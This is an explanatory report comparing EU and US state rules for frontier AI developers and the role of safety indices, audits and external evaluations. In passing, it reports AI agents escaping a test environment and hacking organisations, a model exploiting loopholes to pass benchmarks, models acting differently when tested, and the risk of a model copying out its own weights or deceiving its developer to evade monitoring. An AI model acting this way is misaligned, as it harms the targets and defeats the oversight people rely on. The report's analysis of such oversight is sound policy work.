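# Frontier AI regulation worldwide and the influence of independent safety indices

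## What are frontier AI rules and safety indices?

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, codes and official agreements that apply to the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on these companies since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office began to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). California has a frontier AI law in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has a voluntary agreement with six companies but no statute so far.

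Private organisations grade many of the same companies on how safely and openly they work. One of these organisations is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also campaigns for AI regulation. In the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), no company scored above a C+.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, compared nine sets of laws, bills, codes and voluntary commitments up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. All nine include four duties: write a safety policy, publish it, assess the risks of each model, and reduce them. They differ in which models and harms they cover, and the EU covers more of both than any American state.

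### Models, thresholds and documents

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was one when it came out in early 2025. This definition is awkward to use in a statute because capabilities keep advancing and there is no agreed scale for measuring them. So legislators mostly use the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy.

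A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which legal duties apply. California's SB 53 sets it at 10^26 FLOP. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's. The European Commission estimated that training a model at that level costs tens of millions.

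Researchers often estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. By this estimate, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

The European threshold is also flexible. Under the Act's text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model with "high impact capabilities" is classed as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, or systemic-risk model for short. A model that passes 10^25 is presumed to have these capabilities, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

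In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models with estimated training compute above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS used Epoch AI's estimates and concludes that SB 53 would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI. That count seems too low, since *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the testing organisation METR, also lists Google and Anthropic among the developers that California and EU law govern. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so a count by outsiders is better read as a minimum.

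A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies severe risks, which thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one. For example, in the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR analysed, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. At the "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, it must also have safeguards in place during development.

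A system card is a developer's report on the testing, risks and safeguards of one model, while the developer's framework is its policy for every model. Anthropic published a system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. METR describes the card's biology tests: trials of how much the model helped novices, a test of whether it could automate work towards acquiring a pathogen, and LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about biology research.

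### Promises, codes and statutes

A safety commitment can have quite different legal force depending on where it sits.

A company faces no legal consequences for dropping a voluntary commitment. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that six companies signed a one-page White House accord on internal controls and outside audits on 29 September 2026, and that President Trump called it "morally binding". The safety frameworks also began as voluntary commitments, and companies have loosened them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments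 had a durable replacement.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sits in between. Signing is optional, but the AI Act behind it is binding law, and the Code sets out steps a company can take to comply with it. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, still has to show by some other adequate means that it complies. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which such a company may face more requests for information and for access to its models. (A second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, has over 180 signatories. It is a separate document, though news reports often call both simply "the Code of Practice".)

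California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. This gives a company's own promises legal force, which is a bigger change than the size of the fine might suggest. But the company still decides what to promise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans. Developers can therefore make violations less likely by keeping their thresholds vague.

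### One claim and five ways to check it

Suppose a developer announces, "We test for biological-weapons risk before release." This implies that the tests took place, that they finished before the release, that they were hard enough to reveal what the model can do, and, presumably, that a bad result could have stopped the launch.

Definitions of "biological-weapons risk" also vary. OpenAI's framework compares the model's help with the tools a novice could use in 2021. Google DeepMind's criterion is added expected harm "at severe scale". SB 53, as reproduced on the Emerging Technology Observatory's page *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. A company could test for one of these in good faith without testing for the others.

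A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and anyone with access to the model can run it. A high score on biology questions is evidence that the model knows things an attacker might want to know, but not evidence of whether or when the company ran any tests. Each result also applies only to a particular model and hazard. The safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker of 17 benchmarks in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant of all models to instructions that attackers hide in the content it processes. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task in 62.8% of cases, against 0.8% for the best model, so the results don't give a single score for Google. The tracker also found that safeguards against biological and chemical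 misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a short test can make a model look safer than it is. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), models can also change their behaviour depending on context, so good conduct in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

A safety index compares companies. An outside body scores several developers on one set of criteria, called indicators, and repeats the exercise. Three indices matter most for the debate about law:

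- The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has a panel of experts grade nine companies from A to F, on evidence sorted under 37 indicators.
- SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk, as a percentage, and CSIS reports a best score of 34%.
- The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models and how they build them.

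For the biology claim, an index can establish whether the company has shown any evidence of testing, and how that evidence compares with its rivals'. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scorecard, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. In the 2025 edition, which CSIS quotes, only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. But the graders work from public documents and a survey that companies fill in themselves, so a company that tests thoroughly without disclosing it can look much like one that never tested.

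In an external evaluation, people from outside the company test the model themselves. They can check whether the developer's result holds up and whether its tests were too easy, but they need adequate access. A released model refuses many questions about pathogens, so a low score may only reflect those refusals, and an attacker who gets round them can use everything the model knows. This is why the EU Code, as Kodama and Chen summarise it, says evaluators should have versions with minimal guardrails where appropriate, and recommends at least twenty business days before release. Evaluators with no legal right of access need the developer's permission. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview while the European Commission was still in talks about access.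 Even a well-equipped evaluator normally learns little about how executives decided to release the model.

An audit can examine what happened at that meeting. An auditor checks the company against a stated standard, with access to information the public doesn't have, such as dated test logs, internal emails, and records of who signed off and what they had read. Of the methods described so far, an audit has the best chance of establishing that testing came before release and that someone took the results into account. Its value depends on the standard. If the standard is the company's own framework and that framework is weak, a clean audit shows only that the company followed it. The White House accord's timetable raises a similar problem. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by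 31 December 2026, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for having minimum standards for their internal controls.

Regulators can also compel companies to cooperate with an inspection. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the EU's AI Office can request documents, fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and run its own evaluation of the model if the answers don't suffice. It sent its first requests in late August 2026, some of them about independent external evaluations. Under SB 53, a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can itself be a violation, so a company may break the law by falsely claiming that it tests its models before release. Some members of Congress want to go further. The draft SAFE AI Act, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would place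 government evaluators inside the companies. Even with legal powers, an inspector who can prove that a company ran a test may still need biologists to judge whether the test was any good.

### Three kinds of influence

An index could affect legislation in three ways, and they would leave different traces.

An index could affect the text of a law if one of its criteria becomes a clause in a bill. Good evidence of this would be a drafting record or a sponsor who names the index. Resemblance alone is weak evidence. For example, the Future of Life Institute grades companies on their whistleblower policies, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers. But a report commissioned by California's governor had recommended such protections, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill sought to implement that report. Some people also work on both indices and policy.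 CSIS notes that the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was a co-author of the California report and a vice-chair of the EU Code's working group on transparency. He is also one of the leaders of Stanford's transparency index. If an idea from that index appears in a law, it may have come through him, without any influence from the published scores.

Low grades could also make legislators more willing to act, even if the text of bills stays the same. CSIS says the poor results from the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI strengthen the case for moving from voluntary commitments to binding law. Evidence of an effect on legislators would include citing grades in hearings or changing position after a new edition, but other causes are hard to rule out. For example, the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, according to its page *AI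 company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. A legislator who quotes the institute's index may have first heard of it from the campaign.

An index could also shape the law without any legislator reading it, by pushing companies into a practice that legislators later make compulsory. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, sixteen of them pledged to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and California and the EU then built frameworks into their rules. The first AI Safety Index came out in November 2024, too late to be the reason frameworks exist, though it may have affected what companies put in them afterwards. Those changes may instead have been a response to the law. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and a company facing a legal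 deadline has a reason to improve its framework whatever its grade.

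## What does the European Union require of the most capable models?

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider (the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the EU market) must document its model and have a copyright policy. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Between the start of enforcement in August 2026 and early December, the European Commission sent questions to about thirty companies and fined none of them.

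### The lower tier

According to CSIS, the basic duties start at 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation and tell companies that build products on its model what the model can and can't do. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers who release a model under an open licence can be exempt from some of the documentation duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the copyright and training-summary duties still apply, and that the exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. Models already on the market in August 2025 have a transition period, so two models from the same company can be under different duties at the same time.

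### How a model enters the upper tier

The model in the earlier example, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, passes 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens by the usual estimate, less than a third of the way through training. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will. A developer that has planned the whole run knows this in advance, so the notification is usually due long before there is a finished model to test. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and Kodama and Chen note that the AI Office can grant a waiver.

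For models below the threshold, the Commission must decide whether to designate them. One trigger is an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of sixty independent experts that advises the AI Office. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel must approve an alert, which has to give reasons and relevant facts. The Commission can then designate the model using criteria such as its number of parameters, dataset size and number of registered users. This route will matter more if developers learn to achieve frontier capabilities with less compute.

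Once a model is in the upper tier, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (organised attempts to find its weaknesses and ways to misuse it);
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattacks.

CSIS describes these duties as broadly worded, with no details about specific measures. Article 55 itself does not specify how long evaluators need with a model or how many days a developer has to report a break-in.

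### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice supplies those details. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only providers of systemic-risk models.

A signatory writes two main documents under that chapter, a safety framework and a Model Report. The Model Report applies the framework to a single model and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Both documents go to the AI Office, which therefore sees more than the public does. Kodama and Chen list four risks that signatories must assess: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The American state bills that CSIS compared do not include manipulation.

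The Code says evaluators should have enough computing power and staff to test models, and documentation that may include the training data and earlier results. Where the risk justifies it and security allows, they should also see internal signals, such as the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Signatories normally have to bring in outside evaluators too.

A signatory must state which attackers it intends to keep away from its model's weights (the trained parameters). At a minimum, these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code counts the model itself as an insider because it might try to copy its own weights out of the company. The minimum doesn't include foreign intelligence services, but the signatory must also plan for "other expected threat actors", which could include them.

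The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report identifying the root cause within 60 days of the resolution.

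The Code also requires signatories to keep risk staff independent and reward them for estimating risk correctly. It bars signatories from retaliating against workers who take evidence of systemic risk to the authorities.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta refused. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter (Soares calls it X, but Kodama and Chen list xAI, which makes the models). Signing is weak evidence of how good a company's safety work is, since Mistral signed and still got an F for risk assessment in the July 2026 AI Safety Index.

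Signing the Code does not exempt a company from the Act, but the AI Office then mainly checks whether the company follows the Code. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that hasn't signed do a gap analysis, comparing its own measures with the Code. Either way, the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. Under Article 101, it must take any commitments the company made under a code into account when it sets the amount.

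In practice, the AI Office seems to measure all providers against the Code, whether or not they have signed it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers either to have signed or to be complying with all three chapters in some other way. If he is right, Meta must still do most of what the Code requires, and by refusing to sign it has lost a simpler way to prove compliance.

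### From an incident to a fine

Suppose thieves copy the weights of the 400-billion-parameter model after it goes on sale. If the developer has signed the Code, it has five days to tell the AI Office.

Staff and contractors can also report anonymously to the AI Office through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build on the model can lodge a complaint under Article 89(2). Members of the public have no equivalent channel. The AI Office has a general complaints tool, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that it excludes the duties of model providers under Articles 53 to 55.

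The AI Office would probably begin with a request for information under Article 91, and could follow it with its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, lets the Commission demand the source code, the weights, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with it. Testers can get every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do, which stops the company from learning which questions they asked.

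The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work. It must consider whether they had a contract with the developer or any other provider in at least the previous twelve months. The developer can object to the Commission's choice.

If the evaluation confirms a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, such as keeping the model off the market based on a preliminary finding.

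Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the file, but only named outside advisers can see other parties' confidential documents in full. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period.

Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million, and the €15 million cap applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The same cap applies to a provider that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. But losing the European market could cost a large developer more than any fine. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that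 he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, on 8 July 2026, less than a month before enforcement began. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, effective 2 December 2026.

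The duties for frontier models seem unchanged. The Commission began enforcing them on schedule, and the reported amendments concern other parts of the Act.

The AI Office's authority over frontier developers' products did change. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Omnibus put the Commission in sole charge of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. New Articles 75a to 75d provide for inspections, binding commitments and fines. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model therefore answers to the AI Office for both the chatbot and the model. The Commission published draft procedures covering AI systems on 12 October and planned to adopt them by the end of the year.

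### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Euractiv reported that month that the Commission had asked AI developers to detail their security practices. The safety questions covered external evaluations, security and the monitoring of models after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

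Reports differ on how many companies the European Commission questioned. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies received questions on safety and about twenty on copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that more than thirty received the copyright questions. Arab48 reports that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than thirty companies, which suggests that thirty is roughly the total for both groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the companies questioned.

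### The agent incidents

Two sets of incidents made public in July 2026 are a harder test of the Act. Agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said both companies had briefed them before going public.

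*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that, after the briefings, the AI Office judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. On 6 November the Office sent both companies more questions.

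The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press, Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This is a weakness in a system that relies on self-reporting, since a company can't meet a five-day deadline for an incident it hasn't noticed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, a Future of Life Institute publication, that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

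The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not announced formal proceedings, although some outlets had called the October requests an investigation.

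### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious argument that the Act does not cover the two sets of incidents, because both happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites a Commission official who said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. KultureGeek also points to Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks from the development of their models. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

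The Commission's case looks strongest for any model that was already on sale when it escaped, because the exclusion covers only the period before a model reaches the market. The Commission's question about which models behaved this way is therefore legally important. For an unreleased model, the official's reading is harder to reconcile with the definition, since an escape is not obviously a release. The companies could also argue about timing, because the duties applied in July 2026 but the power to fine began only in August.

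### Too much or too little?

Industry's main complaint about the Code is that it goes further than the Act. CSIS reports that the dispute centred on outside evaluations, which the Act treats as an option and the Code normally requires. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework". This is a good argument for outside testing, but it doesn't address the complaint that the Code exceeds the Act, and the better reply to that is that companies don't have to sign the Code.

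The American government objects on other grounds. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The Commission can point out that it questioned Chinese companies too, and Virkkunen argues that competition is now so fierce that companies may release products they haven't tested enough. But the first proceedings would be against two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. That would add to the dispute, because Washington would probably think they were singled out for being American.

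Civil society groups mostly fear that the Commission will be too timid. Before enforcement began, researchers and organisations including SaferAI urged it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. In a November open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to independently check claims about compute and test results. Such checks require staff, and Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that only 40 of the Office's 140 people worked on AI safety.

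The Commission says enforcement starts with dialogue. An official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the first step is always a request for information, after which investigations may follow. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to shape how it works for years. The six months end at the start of February 2027, so proceedings in December or January would still fall within that period.

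## What have American states enacted?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws. All three are milder than SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the next month. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed and New York and Illinois largely copied.

### The bill that failed

In CSIS's view, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) went much further than the EU's AI Act. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million. Developers would have needed a way to shut down a model and its copies if it exceeded certain risk thresholds. Companies that rent out computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities. The bill also placed duties on auditors, set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and extended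 its whistleblower rules to contractors and subcontractors.

None of the three enacted laws contains the shutdown duty or the duties on computing companies, and none protects contractors who report risks. All three replaced the training-cost test with a test of the developer's revenue. California dropped the 72-hour deadline, but New York and Illinois restored it.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this "could give the public a false sense of security", because a smaller specialised model might turn out to be as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the 10^26 threshold and, through its revenue test, limits most duties to companies with high revenue. An earlier draft told the attorney general to alert the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but legislators removed that provision.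 California's Department of Technology will review the law's definitions each year, but it can only recommend changes. The veto message therefore probably doesn't give Newsom's whole reason for the veto, and CSIS also reports heavy opposition from industry.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill narrower than its predecessor and its approach "light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

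The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, distinguishes two classes of company. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a new company that has raised billions but has little revenue could train a frontier model and ignore these duties without owing it.

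A large developer must also publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers, the security of model weights and the developer's internal use of its models. In its transparency reports, it must summarise the risk assessments for each model and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to involve any. A system card can serve as a transparency report. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions and keeps the unredacted text for five years.

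California requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The state's definition of catastrophic risk covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have a much weaker argument in California than under the EU's Act that the law doesn't reach a model in testing.

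The duty to report incidents is much narrower, however. A critical safety incident must be one of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
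- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first item. A signatory to the EU Code would have to report it within five days. The July attack on Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI models would be hard to fit under any of the first three items. It might fall under the fourth, but only if the agents deceived OpenAI.

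### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. CSIS reports that earlier versions protected whistleblowers and barred developers from deploying high-risk models. The bill that reached Governor Kathy Hochul also required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

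Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment, signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law, including its definition of covered models, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. It also removed the ban on high-risk deployment, the audit requirement and the whistleblower protections.

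New York kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can write rules. That power could matter more than the differences in wording, because the office can add detail without returning to the legislature. SB 53 gives California's agencies almost no such power.

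Commentators disagree about how much detail the amended New York law requires. Kodama and Chen say New York requires more detailed frameworks than California, while the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, calls the two states' framework duties identical. The new office's rules could settle the question.

Illinois came third. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows SB 53 almost word for word in its definitions and framework topics, and adds a yearly independent audit. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they have facts to support a reasonable belief that one occurred. (CSIS lists fifteen days for Illinois, which doesn't match the enacted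 text.)

Illinois also has something close to a register. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company, its offices, its contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more. The developer must renew it every year and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The state doesn't judge whether the model is safe, so this is not a licence. Developers that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

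The state must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list should help establish how many developers the laws cover, though it will depend on companies' own calculations of their training compute.

The three laws compare as follows:

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
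| What developers publish | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Same two documents | Same two documents, plus audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with special court remedies | None in the Act | Yes, without the special remedies |
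| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Attorney general; the emergency management agency for disclosure statements |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

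New York's penalty figures are less certain than the others because they come from *What the RAISE Act Does*, a summary by the news site AlgeriaTech. The site says the Department of Financial Services imposes the penalties, but the law firm Davis Polk notes that the attorney general can also enforce some of the duties.

California and Illinois protect whistleblowers differently, and the difference would matter most in court. In California, an employee who sues must show that reporting a danger contributed to the company's retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. These protections cover staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents, while other employees rely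 on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois copied the ban on retaliation and the internal anonymous reporting channel, but not the rules on proof and fees. Its law also gives individuals no right to sue, so an employee who suffers retaliation would have to use the state's existing Whistleblower Act.

Both states have also prepared for federal rules. California may let a developer meet its incident duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois can accept federal compliance in place of its whole Act, but only if the federal standard requires audits at least as strict as its own. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly allowed a developer to satisfy one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules of the EU Code, an option that SB 315 does not include.

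### Liable for its own promises

SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding but leaves the developer to decide what to promise.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for biological risk before release, but the developer skips the test for one model because it is running late. SB 53 does not require the test, but the attorney general can sue the developer for breaking its own framework. If the developer falsely announces that the test took place, that is a separate violation, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

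Suppose a competitor's framework says the company "may consider" outside testing "as appropriate". If the competitor also skips the test, it has not broken any commitment. Only the company that made the clearer promise is liable, even though both did the same thing. A lawyer advising either company would have good reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

Many frameworks are already vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and their thresholds often relied on unmeasurable terms like "severe". The researchers add that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.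 They did their assessment in 2025, before SB 53 applied, so the law can't have caused the vagueness they found, but it may give companies a reason to stay vague or become vaguer.

A developer can also weaken the promises in its framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the example, the first company could have deleted its promise of outside testing shortly before the release. It would have had to explain this publicly, which is a deterrent, but probably a smaller one than the risk of a lawsuit.

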